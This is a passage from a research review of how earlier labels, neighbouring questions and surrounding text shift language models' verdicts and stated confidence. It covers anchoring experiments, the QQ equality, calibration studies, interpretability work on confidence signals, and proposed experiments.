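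A second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues gives cleaner evidence of assimilation. GPT-4.1 classified messages from marketing campaigns as compliant, drifting from the campaign's description, or prohibited. For each of 219 messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as an earlier verdict. The model's agreement with that label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without the label, it switched 17 to the wrong label shown.

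An earlier label also made existing errors harder to correct. On 222 other messages that an older classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time without the old label in view and 11.3% of the time with it.

### A regularity in survey answers

Surveys of people suggest a different way to study how one answer affects another. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. But the share who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

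*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) explains the QQ ("quantum question") equality, the rule that the share of people who give matching answers to two yes-or-no questions is the same in either order. A theory that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement predicts this rule, and the equality holds closely in 72 datasets, mostly national surveys.

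Ordinary repetition can produce the same result. Suppose that 50% of people would say yes to question A if it came first, and 70% to question B. After answering one question, each person has a 20% chance of simply repeating the answer. Otherwise, they answer the second question as if it had come first, whatever they said before. Out of 100 people, the results would be:

| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
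|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 38 | 42 |
| Yes to A only | 12 | 12 |
| Yes to B only | 28 | 28 |
| No to both | 22 | 18 |

The order of the questions changes how many people say yes to each. Question A gets 50 yeses when it comes first and 54 when it comes second, while question B gets 70 when it comes first and 66 when it comes second. But 60 people give matching answers in both orders.

The equality would hold even if people tended to reverse their previous answer. If the 20% chance were of reversing the previous answer rather than repeating it, 40 people would give matching answers in either order. The equality therefore can't be used to distinguish assimilation from contrast. It tests whether the influence is balanced between the two orders, and it can fail if, for example, people repeat a yes more often than a no.

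Kang applied the test to one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old polls. He asked the model the first question and recorded the probability of each answer. He then wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn, asked the second question, and recorded the probabilities again. He combined the probabilities to get the share of matching answers in each question order, as if many people had responded.

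Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality, but Kang warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. For 17 of the pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Asking the model to play a survey respondent barely helped, since seven of the eight pairs tested that way had the same problem. Swapping the labels A and B between the answers also changed the test's outcome for four of 13 pairs.

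The test needs questions on which the model's probabilities are well away from 0 and 1. If every probability is 0 or 1, the model's answers are like those of a single respondent rather than a population. If it answers yes to both questions in either order, the equality holds exactly. If it answers yes to both in one order but yes and no in the other, the share of matching answers goes from 100% to 0%. Neither result shows how strongly one answer usually influences another.

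### What decides the direction?

Whether an earlier judgement pulls the next one towards it or pushes it away may depend mostly on which item it was about. A score or label for the same item pulled verdicts towards it, while judgements of other items mostly pushed the next one away. A model may treat an earlier score as evidence about the text and an earlier proposal as a standard for comparison. That would explain this pattern, but not why a slot-machine number that belongs to no item also attracts answers. The explanation is untested, because the experiments used different models, tasks and scales, and none compared the effect of giving a score to the target item with that of giving the same score to a neighbouring item.

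The experiments also differed in who wrote the earlier judgements. Models wrote them in the experiments that found contrast, while researchers supplied the numbers and labels in those that found assimilation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested how authorship affects confidence in a single answer. Presenting a model's own answer as if the user had written it reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%. Nobody seems to have tried this with neighbouring items. An experimenter could put the verdicts on the first ten proposals in the user's prompt and see whether the verdict on the eleventh still contrasts with them.

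Contrast might also come from using the same scale for every item. After giving one item a high score, a model may give another high score only to a better item, even if its assessment of the next item is unchanged. If so, the contrast should shrink when the answer format changes between items, for example from a verdict to a score from 0 to 100, as in the control for confidence leak. The experiments with different numbers of options show that the answer format can affect the direction of the effect, but they tested the influence of irrelevant numbers rather than earlier items.

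A model might also keep its acceptances near a quota, such as 20 of 30 proposals, and so become stricter as they accumulate. Li and Ding did not test this directly, but their results count against a simple quota. Every earlier acceptance should then matter about equally, but Gemini's verdicts depended only on the verdict just before, and Claude's depended on that one most. A quota should also make the number of acceptances similar in every batch, but strictness varied widely between batches.

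Some models follow a quota if the prompt states one. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) told six models that a passage contained exactly two more or two fewer language errors than it did. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number, which was four above the lower one. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more.

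In one case, GPT-4o found one of a passage's four errors when the prompt didn't say how many there were. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones. Yang points out that the models may have been following instructions, so this is not clear evidence of anchoring. It also doesn't show that models set quotas for themselves.

For stated confidence, the two lines of evidence suggest opposite effects. A high score for one claim could act as an anchor and raise the next score, or it could lower the next score because it is the model's own judgement of another item. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by changing an earlier score from 95 to 55, keeping the claims and the other earlier scores the same, and measuring how the next score changes.

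## Does stated confidence move with the other questions?

A model's stated confidence changes with the text around a question, but it is unclear how much of that change comes from other questions. In one direct comparison, a model rated its own unfinished reasoning more highly when its context included an earlier, unrelated problem. There is only indirect evidence that the order and content of other questions affect confidence, and none on the effect of their difficulty.

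### The same reasoning, rated in different contexts

*Reasoning Shift* makes the direct comparison. Qwen3-32B solved problems from MATH-500, and the researchers replaced the last 64 tokens of its reasoning with a sentence in which the model starts to estimate its confidence. The model then chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers varied only what came before the problem, which was nothing, a short or long piece of Shakespeare, or an earlier turn with a different problem.

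The model nearly always gave one of the two highest ratings, so the researchers counted how often it gave the highest. They repeated the test with a number from 0 to 99 instead of a phrase, and with only the first half of the reasoning. These are the results for reasoning the model wrote when the prompt contained only that problem.

| What the model rated | Alone | After 128 tokens of Shakespeare | After 16,000 tokens | After one earlier problem |
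|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished reasoning, with phrases | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Nearly finished reasoning, with numbers | 85.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| First half of the reasoning | 38.0% | 50.3% | 57.8% | 48.6% |

Every kind of added context raised the share of top ratings. The reasoning was identical across each row, so better reasoning can't explain the rise. The model could still have reached a different final answer, but it checks its work less when other text is present, and less checking doesn't justify more confidence. The rise therefore looks like distortion. But the researchers did not compare the ratings with accuracy, so the lower ratings the model gave when it saw a question alone may have been the less accurate ones.

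The average change in confidence is small. "Highly likely" stands for 80% to 90% and "Almost certain" for 90% to 100%. Using the midpoints of these ranges, a rise in "Almost certain" ratings from 62.0% to 78.4% of answers adds 1.6 percentage points to mean confidence. When the model gave its confidence as a number, it mostly chose between 98 and 99, so the mean hardly moved. But a system that accepts only "Almost certain" answers would accept 16 more out of every 100.

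It is also unclear whether the earlier problem had an effect because it was a problem or whether any extra text would do the same. On nearly finished reasoning, its effect fell between those of the short and long Shakespeare passages. On the first half of the reasoning, even 128 tokens of Shakespeare had a slightly larger effect. The researchers did not measure confidence with two problems in one prompt, although that arrangement lowered accuracy the most.

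In ordinary use, the context affects both the model's reasoning and its confidence rating. The researchers also collected reasoning that the model had written after an earlier problem, and had the model rate it with and without that problem in the prompt. This makes it possible to separate the two effects.

| What the model rated | Written and rated alone | Written after another problem, rated alone | Written and rated after another problem |
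|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished reasoning, with phrases | 62.0% | 46.8% | 70.5% |
| Nearly finished reasoning, with numbers | 85.9% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| First half of the reasoning | 38.0% | 22.5% | 31.8% |

In the first row, the share of top ratings rises by 8.5 points overall. When the model rates the reasoning alone, the share is 15.2 points lower for reasoning written after another problem, perhaps because that reasoning contains fewer checks. Putting the other problem back in view then raises the share by 23.7 points. With numbers, the two effects almost cancel, and on the first half there is an overall fall of 6.2 points. An experimenter who compared only the first and last columns could report a rise, almost no change or a fall, and would miss that the context raised the ratings of identical reasoning every time.

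### Three questions in one prompt

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *MAC-Tuning*, measured confidence in actual batches. They gave Llama 3 8B three questions per prompt, then showed it the questions with its answers and asked whether it was sure of each answer. The model replied "I am sure" or "I am unsure" for each one. They computed ECE from the probability that the model assigned to being sure, so their measure mixes stated and token confidence.

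They also fine-tuned the model in several ways. For the confidence training, they labelled an answer "sure" if the model had got it right in a batch of three questions and "unsure" otherwise. Their own method, MAC-Tuning, trains the model on the answers first and then on the confidence labels. The table gives the ECE of each version with three questions per prompt.

| Questions | Untuned | Trained on answers only | Trained on both at once | MAC-Tuning |
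|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a story (CoQA) | 22.6% | 15.1% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Facts (ParaRel) | 40.8% | 12.6% | 65.3% | 3.6% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 52.8% | 36.1% | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 43.8% | 17.9% | 18.3% | 12.5% |
| Linked tasks (MTI-Bench) | 17.7% | 16.9% | 33.7% | 13.4% |
| Linked questions about a table (SQA) | 35.4% | 21.0% | 31.7% | 14.6% |

Training on answers and confidence in separate steps lowers the average ECE over the six datasets from the untuned model's 35.5% to 9.1%, while training on both together only lowers it to 35.1%. Training on answers alone lowers it to 19.9%, which is more than half of the improvement from separate training. Better answers may explain this part, because high confidence is less of an error when more answers are right.

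The method also worked on Qwen2-7B, though less well. The model's ECE fell from 37.8% to 9.6% on factual questions and from 54.6% to 29.2% on questions about a table. When the researchers trained Llama only on questions about tables, its ECE on four other datasets was between 9% and 16%, so what it learned applied beyond the dataset it was trained on.

These results don't show whether the three questions affected each other, because Huang and colleagues do not report the untuned model's ECE on the same questions asked alone, and it might be just as high. ECE also doesn't show whether the model was too sure or not sure enough. The story questions add a complication because all the questions in a batch were about the same story and could contain clues to one another.

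Another version of the model, which the researchers trained on single questions and tested on three at a time, allows a better comparison. Its ECE was 10.7% to 44.5%, much worse than MAC-Tuning's. That gap alone doesn't show that confidence learned on single questions fails to carry over to batches, because the answer and the confidence label appear together in the published example of this version's training data. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the version that learned both at once from batches of three. The model trained on single questions did worse than that version on stories and exams, much better on facts, and about equally well on word problems, which doesn't clearly show an effect of the other questions.

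Huang and colleagues varied the number of questions but reported only accuracy, which they define as the share of right answers among those the model was sure of. For a model tuned on batches of three questions, this share rose from 54.6% with one question per prompt to 63.7% with five on the exam questions, but fell from 71.1% to 67.7% on word problems. Either change could come from the answers themselves or from which answers the model said it was sure of.

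### Hard and easy neighbours

No study seems to have varied only the difficulty of the other questions and measured a model's stated confidence in its answer to the same target question. There is good evidence on how stated confidence varies with the target question's own difficulty, which is easy to mistake for evidence on the effect of the other questions.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the hard-easy effect in 11 models. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on easier science questions and reading tests. Across all the question sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

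The researchers also built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could change while keeping the kind of question the same. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the real probability. For the 1-year range, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, mean confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

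A difference between two test sets can show an effect of the neighbouring questions only if the same target question appears in both. Suppose one prompt contained ten of the hardest LifeEval questions and another contained ten of the easiest. The model might well be overconfident by about 25 points on the hard list and underconfident by about 11 on the easy one. But the models produced those same gaps when each question had its own prompt, so the gaps could appear even if the questions in each list had no effect on each other.

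Michael and colleagues measured how fast a model's overconfidence grows as the best achievable accuracy falls, which shows how loosely its confidence follows its chance of being right. A model scores about 0 if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, and about 1 if its confidence stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05 and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the six others averaged 0.73.

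This matters in batches because hard neighbouring questions can lower accuracy on the target question. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points. With a score of 0.75, confidence would fall by only a quarter as much, or 2.5 points, and the distortion would be +7.5 points. With a score of 1, confidence would not change and the distortion would be the full +10 points. However, the LifeEval scores describe how confidence responds to visible difficulty in the question, and a model's confidence may respond even less to errors caused by neighbouring questions.

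People were more confident about later questions of medium difficulty after starting with hard questions than after starting with easy ones. Nobody seems to know whether models do the same.

### Earlier turns and longer lists

To test whether order affects stated confidence, a study could shuffle the same questions and record the model's confidence in each answer. Xie and Alanwar shuffled questions and recorded the verdicts, but there seems to be no comparable study of stated confidence. The closest substitutes are conversations in which the model reports its confidence after different amounts of earlier text.

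*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on lists of 10 or 20 word pairs. For each pair, the model either copied the second word from the prompt or made one up. The models then judged whether each word had come from the prompt or from themselves, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The longer list lowered confidence slightly, with an odds ratio of 0.94. If half of the ratings were above a given level after the short list, about 48.5% would be above it after the long one.

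The average effect is small, but the differences between conditions are larger. When the models received feedback after every answer, the longer list lowered confidence much more. For words from the prompt, 50% confidence would fall to about 34% if the reported odds ratios multiply in the usual way. But without feedback, the longer list seems to have raised confidence slightly for words the models had made up.

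There are several reasons not to rely on the figure of 0.94. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) even with 72,000 judgements, and the analysis seems to treat them as independent, although each conversation produced 10 or 20 of them. The effect was also far smaller than the differences between models. A longer list can make it harder to remember where a word came from, so lower confidence could be justified. Finally, the models rated their confidence about the source of a word, not about whether an answer was right.

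Two other studies kept the conversation on one question. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three commercial models a question and then made four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" From the first turn to the fifth, mean confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude's change was statistically significant.

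These averages come from just 15 questions per model. Almost all of the drop in Claude's confidence came from five open-ended questions, where it fell by 9.4 points. On five factual questions, no model's confidence changed, but it was already close to 100%.

The study's results on calibration are harder to interpret. In a control condition, the models answered the same questions five times in separate conversations, and Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. Nothing carries over between separate conversations, so the fall must come from the measurement, perhaps because scoring open-ended answers as right or wrong is unreliable. The rises in ECE that Harshavardhan reports for GPT-5.2 in long conversations may be unreliable for the same reason.

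Tran used a larger sample of 200 trivia questions. One follow-up message asked the model to answer briefly again and to keep its first answer unless it was sure of a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence then fell by 0.10 on average, while its token confidence rose by 0.14.

Tran attributes the fall in stated confidence mainly to the number of turns, but he also found that it fell by only 0.01 when the second message was just "Again, briefly". The longer second message asks for the same thing but also mentions that the model might be wrong, and that hint may have caused most of the fall. No other model family showed the fall consistently, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four of the main follow-up messages.

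Earlier text can therefore raise or lower stated confidence, depending on the model and the wording. None of the three studies placed a different question before the target and then moved it, so they provide little evidence about the effect of question order in a batch.

### What the neighbours contain

Confidence scores included with neighbouring questions seem to influence the model's own scores. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the scores attached to solved examples in the prompt. Very high example scores pushed the model's scores up. Giving every example the same score tended to make the model's scores more alike, and so less useful for judging which answers to trust. This is assimilation to scores that the researchers wrote, not to the model's own earlier scores.

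Even a prompt with a single real question can contain confidence scores for other questions. One prompt in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) shows the answer format with two placeholder questions, answered with confidences of 0.4 and 0.7. If example scores pull the model's scores towards them, confidence measured with this prompt partly reflects the examples. Comparisons between batches and single questions should use the same format examples in both, or none.

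Solved examples don't reliably improve calibration. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the Brier scores of three models' stated confidence with and without three examples. On school word problems, the examples improved the score slightly for every model, such as from 0.0455 to 0.0429 for Qwen3-8B. On trivia, they made it slightly worse for every model, with Qwen3-8B going from 0.2459 to 0.2724. Since a Brier score combines confidence with accuracy, these figures don't show whether confidence rose or fell.

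The other questions in a prompt may also carry real information about how well the model is doing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept a series of contracts in which failure was costly, with their earlier attempts and the outcomes still in the context. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident as they gained experience, but many others did not. The models that lowered their confidence were justified in doing so. An ordinary batch of questions gives a model much less reason to adjust its confidence, because the model doesn't learn which of its earlier answers were right.

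Remarks that contain no information about the question can affect stated confidence too. Criticism, approval and irrelevant cues all raised it in the experiments with example scores. They also weakened its relation to token confidence, so the higher scores were probably not a response to better evidence. Asking the model to base its score on its token probabilities did not significantly help.

It is still unknown whether the subject of a neighbouring question affects stated confidence. A separate test in *Reasoning Shift* replaced Shakespeare's plays with mathematical lemmas and their proofs. The two models tested shortened their reasoning about as much as they had with the plays, and their accuracy changed by less than half a point. The test did not measure confidence, but if confidence behaves similarly, the amount of surrounding text may matter more than its subject.

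*Language Models Prefer What They Know* shows a model two questions with its answers to both and asks which answer it is more confident about. Each question is meant to affect the judgement, because the model is comparing the two answers. The model only picks one of them, so its choice can't show whether the other question would have changed a confidence score given to either answer.

### Confidence stuck near 100%

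Many models report such high confidence that a shift would be hard to see. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them but got 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than chance, although signals inside the model separated right from wrong answers much better.

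If the other questions made such a model slightly more or less sure, its reported confidence might not change. Confidence of 99% also can't rise by more than a point but can fall by many, so an experiment with easy factual questions could find only decreases even if other questions push confidence up and down equally often. Harshavardhan's finding that confidence didn't move on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that confidence in facts is stable.

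Rounding hides shifts in a similar way. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100 mostly use a few round numbers. In the LifeEval test, 91% of the confidence scores from models without reasoning were multiples of 5, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

Suppose a model rounds its confidence to the nearest 5, and the other questions in the prompt lower the unrounded value by 1 point. If the unrounded values are spread evenly, the stated confidence stays the same for four answers out of five and falls by 5 points for the fifth. The mean still falls by 1 point, so a large enough sample would reveal the shift. But if every unrounded value starts above 98.5, the model states 100 both before and after the shift, so it can't be detected at any sample size.

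Even when confidence is at its ceiling, however, other questions can still cause distortion by lowering accuracy. Shifts in confidence are easier to see if the model reports a range of confidence values across the target questions when each is asked alone.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on how the difficulty of the other questions affects confidence should hold everything else constant. It could start with a few hundred factual questions that a model gets right about half the time. The model first answers each question alone. In every later prompt, the researchers show the question with that same answer and ask only for the model's confidence in it. Because the answer's correctness never changes, any difference in mean confidence between conditions is distortion.

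The researchers would then vary the following:

- **Difficulty.** The target appears among questions that the model nearly always gets right, or among questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Separate runs sort the questions by difficulty, so that luck doesn't affect the sorting. Both sets have the same length, format and mix of subjects, because extra text alone can raise confidence.
- **Slot.** The target comes first, in the middle or last. People took around 14 trials to adapt their cut-offs to a new level of difficulty, so the batch should have at least 20 items.
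- **Visible answers.** The neighbours appear with the model's own answers or as bare questions. If difficulty matters only when the answers are visible, the model is probably responding to its earlier answers and not to the questions. The answers should come without confidence scores, which could act as anchors.
- **Wording.** In a baseline condition, the neighbours stay the same and only the request for confidence changes.

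*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models advice about their first answer and compared those that could see that answer with those that could not. The missing experiment would make a similar comparison but hide the answers to neighbouring questions instead.

Small edits to a prompt can change stated confidence, so the wording baseline matters. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave their confidence on 100 questions under two requests with the same meaning, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that confidence was more stable across different requests in larger models, so each model needs its own baseline.

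These correlations also give a rough idea of how many questions the experiment needs. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the correlation between two wordings is 0.86. The difference between a question's two scores then has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.86)), or about 8 points. The experiment would need about 125 targets to have an 80% chance of detecting a mean shift of 2 points at the usual 5% level. With 15 targets, the shift would have to be nearly 6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

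Each target question should also appear alone, and after irrelevant text as long as the other questions. Suppose mean confidence is 70% alone, 74% among easy questions and 78% among hard ones. Other questions then raise confidence by 6 points on average, and hard ones raise it by 4 points more than easy ones, which is contrast. If the figures for easy and hard questions were swapped, the result would be assimilation. Comparing only the target alone with the target among hard questions would show a rise of 8 points, but not how much of it came from difficulty. If mean confidence after the irrelevant text were 76%, the average rise of 6 points would have nothing to do with the added text being questions.

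A run of hard questions could still be a good reason to expect the target question to be tricky. Researchers could rule this out by stating in the prompt that the questions come from a random mixture. If the model's confidence still depended on the difficulty of the neighbouring questions, that dependence would be unjustified.

In a second stage, the model would answer the whole batch itself and give its confidence in each answer. Accuracy could then change along with confidence, as it does in practice, so the researchers would need several attempts per question to measure the change in accuracy and subtract it from the change in confidence. Comparing the two stages would show how much of the distortion comes from the confidence report and how much comes from confidence that fails to follow changes in the answers.

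## Do the model's internal signals move as well?

A researcher who distrusts a model's stated confidence can look at its token probabilities or activations instead. These signals also change with the surrounding text, but no experiment seems to have isolated the effect of other questions in the prompt on them. A detailed account of how a model produces a confidence rating suggests where those questions could interfere, and experiments with other kinds of context show how much the internal signals can change.

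### How a model produces a confidence rating

Kumaran and colleagues tested two explanations of how a model comes to report its confidence. It might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer. Or it might automatically form a confidence signal as it finishes answering, then retrieve that signal when asked.

Most of their experiments used trivia questions and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Each prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, more than a hundred tokens of instructions about confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so what the model computes at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating.

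In the first experiment, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions at a single token. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in later layers (30 to 35), while steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The effect at the line break suggests that the model doesn't work out its confidence only at the end.

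In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's activations with average values, and the model's stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at a single token. Doing this at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing it at the next token recovered none. The line break therefore holds enough information to drive part of the rating even when the rest of the prompt contains no usable answer.

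That information might still be the content of the answer, which the model later uses to compute its confidence. To rule this out, the researchers took the line break's activations from a low-confidence question and inserted them as the model processed the prompt for a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence produced no such shift.

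The last experiment blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked link | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | about 10%, the same as for an irrelevant token | – |
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22–28 |
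| From the line break to the final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |

Information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon, rather than reaching the colon directly from the question and answer. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information also travels through the instructions in between.

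The retrieved signal contains information beyond token confidence. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and exam questions. The reasoning model Magistral Small was a partial exception because replacing its activations at the line break with an average did not disrupt its ratings. Its written reasoning apparently carried the same information. The researchers therefore think the models produce ratings mainly through retrieval, but not necessarily only that way. They did not vary the wording within each prompt format or identify which parts of the attention mechanism do the retrieving. Blocking attention can also miss information that has already moved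 in an earlier layer.

### Where other questions could interfere

This account suggests that neighbouring questions could affect a rating at four points. The predictions in the table are inferences, because the experiments used one question at a time.

| When neighbours interfere | What should happen | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| While the model answers | The answer changes, or becomes more or less likely to be right | Fix the answer in advance, and the shift should disappear |
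| While the signal forms | The signal at the line break changes, but only because of text before it | Move the line break's activations from the batch into a prompt with the target alone, and the shift should follow |
| When the model retrieves the signal | Confidence in the neighbours mixes into the rating of the target | Swap the activations at the line break after a neighbour's answer, and the target's rating should change |
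| When the model turns the signal into a rating | The same signal produces a different number or phrase | Change the rating scale or the earlier ratings, and the shift should change |

Xie and Alanwar separated the effect of the neighbouring questions' text on verdicts from the effect of the model's own earlier answers. Both could have an effect at any of these points.

Batching most obviously changes the retrieval step. The context contains one answer and one confidence signal when there is one question, and 25 of each when there are 25. If the model rates each answer right after giving it, the right signal is also the nearest, but if it gives all its answers before rating any, it has to pick out the right signal each time.

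Suppose a model bases 90% of a rating on the target question's own signal and 10% on the average signal of the neighbouring questions. A target with a signal of 0.6 then gets a rating of 0.63 among easy questions with signals of 0.9, and 0.57 among hard ones with signals of 0.3. This kind of mixing can only pull ratings towards the neighbours' signals (assimilation), so a contrast effect would have to come from another step.

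In *Reasoning Shift*, Qwen3-32B gave identical reasoning higher ratings when the prompt also contained passages from Shakespeare. Those passages contain no other answers with confidence signals and no earlier ratings to copy, so the rise in this case must have another cause, such as a change in how the confidence signal forms or in how the model uses the scale.

The authorship study mentioned earlier, by Sanz-Guerrero and two co-authors, also shows that context can change a model's confidence in a fixed answer. Across six open models, average confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own than as the user's, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a phrase. P(True) uses no rating scale, so the effect can't come entirely from how the models turn a signal into a number. The effect might be larger for phrases because choosing a phrase adds its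 own bias.

That last step can change a rating greatly. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied it in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They had each model rate its own wrong answers, then replaced those answers with the right ones. In some cases the right answer got a much lower rating. By comparing the activations in these cases, they traced the inflated ratings to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the last token before the rating.

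Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high ratings in these cases. Many of the same components were responsible on all three sets of questions the researchers tested. Adjusting ten components reduced Qwen's ECE on one set from 0.49 to 0.11. This didn't change the answers, because the model had already given them. If neighbouring questions affect these components, the model's ratings could change while its answers and its earlier confidence signal stay the same.

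### Accuracy and stated confidence have separate directions

Miao and Ungar give another reason to expect this. Besides the probe that predicted how often Qwen2.5-7B would get a question right, they fitted one that predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04 in every layer, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

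Moving the activations 10 units along the direction for stated confidence changes the reading along the direction for accuracy by at most 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 units. Neighbouring questions could therefore change the confidence a model reports while barely changing its internal estimate of its accuracy.

Perpendicular directions can still carry related information. Height and weight are perpendicular axes on a graph, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar looked for a hidden link by finding ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, instead of one. The two sets were about as far apart as random sets would be. Removing all ten accuracy directions from the activations left 96% to 99% of the power to predict stated confidence, and removing the ten confidence directions left 72% to 96% of the power to predict accuracy. The two sets were still weakly linked. The strongest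 correlation Miao and Ungar could find between them was 0.40 in one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 in most others.

Steering a model's activations along the direction for stated confidence changes the confidence it reports. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems. Steering one way along this direction raised the average to 86%, and steering the other way lowered it to 18%. In these tests, the model rated its confidence without solving the problem. When it did both in one response, stronger steering also made its solutions less accurate.

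The relationship also depended on the prompt. In a separate analysis, Miao and Ungar computed the directions by subtracting average activations. The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, and −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the confidence signal. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request for a solution may have been enough to cause the reversal. Batch prompts often ask for answers and ratings together, so a probe fitted on prompts that ask only for ratings may not work well on them.

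These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that rated their chances before answering, whereas Gemma rated answers it had already given. Ratings made after answering may draw more on the model's estimate of its accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a less complete separation, in which stated confidence and token confidence each reflect part of a richer signal inside the model.

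That signal also affects whether the model answers. When four large models could decline to answer multiple-choice questions, their stated confidence helped predict whether they did, even after accounting for token confidence. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence just before its answer made it decline less often. Yet Kumaran and colleagues found that steering at the last token before the answer did not change Gemma's stated confidence. Neighbouring questions might therefore change how often a model declines without changing its stated confidence, so an experiment should record both.

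### The same answer, a different token confidence

Kim and Kang found that an answer's token confidence is very different after a bare question than after the prompt that produced it, even though token confidence may seem more objective than a number the model writes. The choice of prompt also changes how token confidence compares with stated confidence. The table shows averages over 20 settings, each combining one of five open models with one of four question sets.

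| | Stated confidence | Token confidence after the bare question | Token confidence after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

Measured by AUROC, token confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence does after the bare question, but better after the original prompt. The difference in AUROC between the two changed by an average of 0.189, which is more than its average size after the bare question (0.145). Rescaling the scores can't explain this change, because AUROC depends only on their order.

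The average ECE hardly changed because large changes in individual settings cancelled out. Within settings, the difference between stated and token confidence changed by an average of 0.287, almost as much as its original size of 0.304. Token confidence was usually too low after the bare question and always too high on average after the original prompt. The better prompt for calibration therefore depended on the model's accuracy, and it was never the original prompt when accuracy was below 50%. By either measure, changing the prompt clearly reversed which kind of confidence looked better in 8 of the 20 settings.

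Most of the change came from the instructions. Asking for a short guess had a large effect, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little. Token confidence was also higher for answers that suited the prompt. Kim and Kang compared two answers that the same model had given to the same question under different instructions. When the prompt contained only the question, the two answers' token confidence differed by only 0.008, but when it was one of the original prompts, the answer written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

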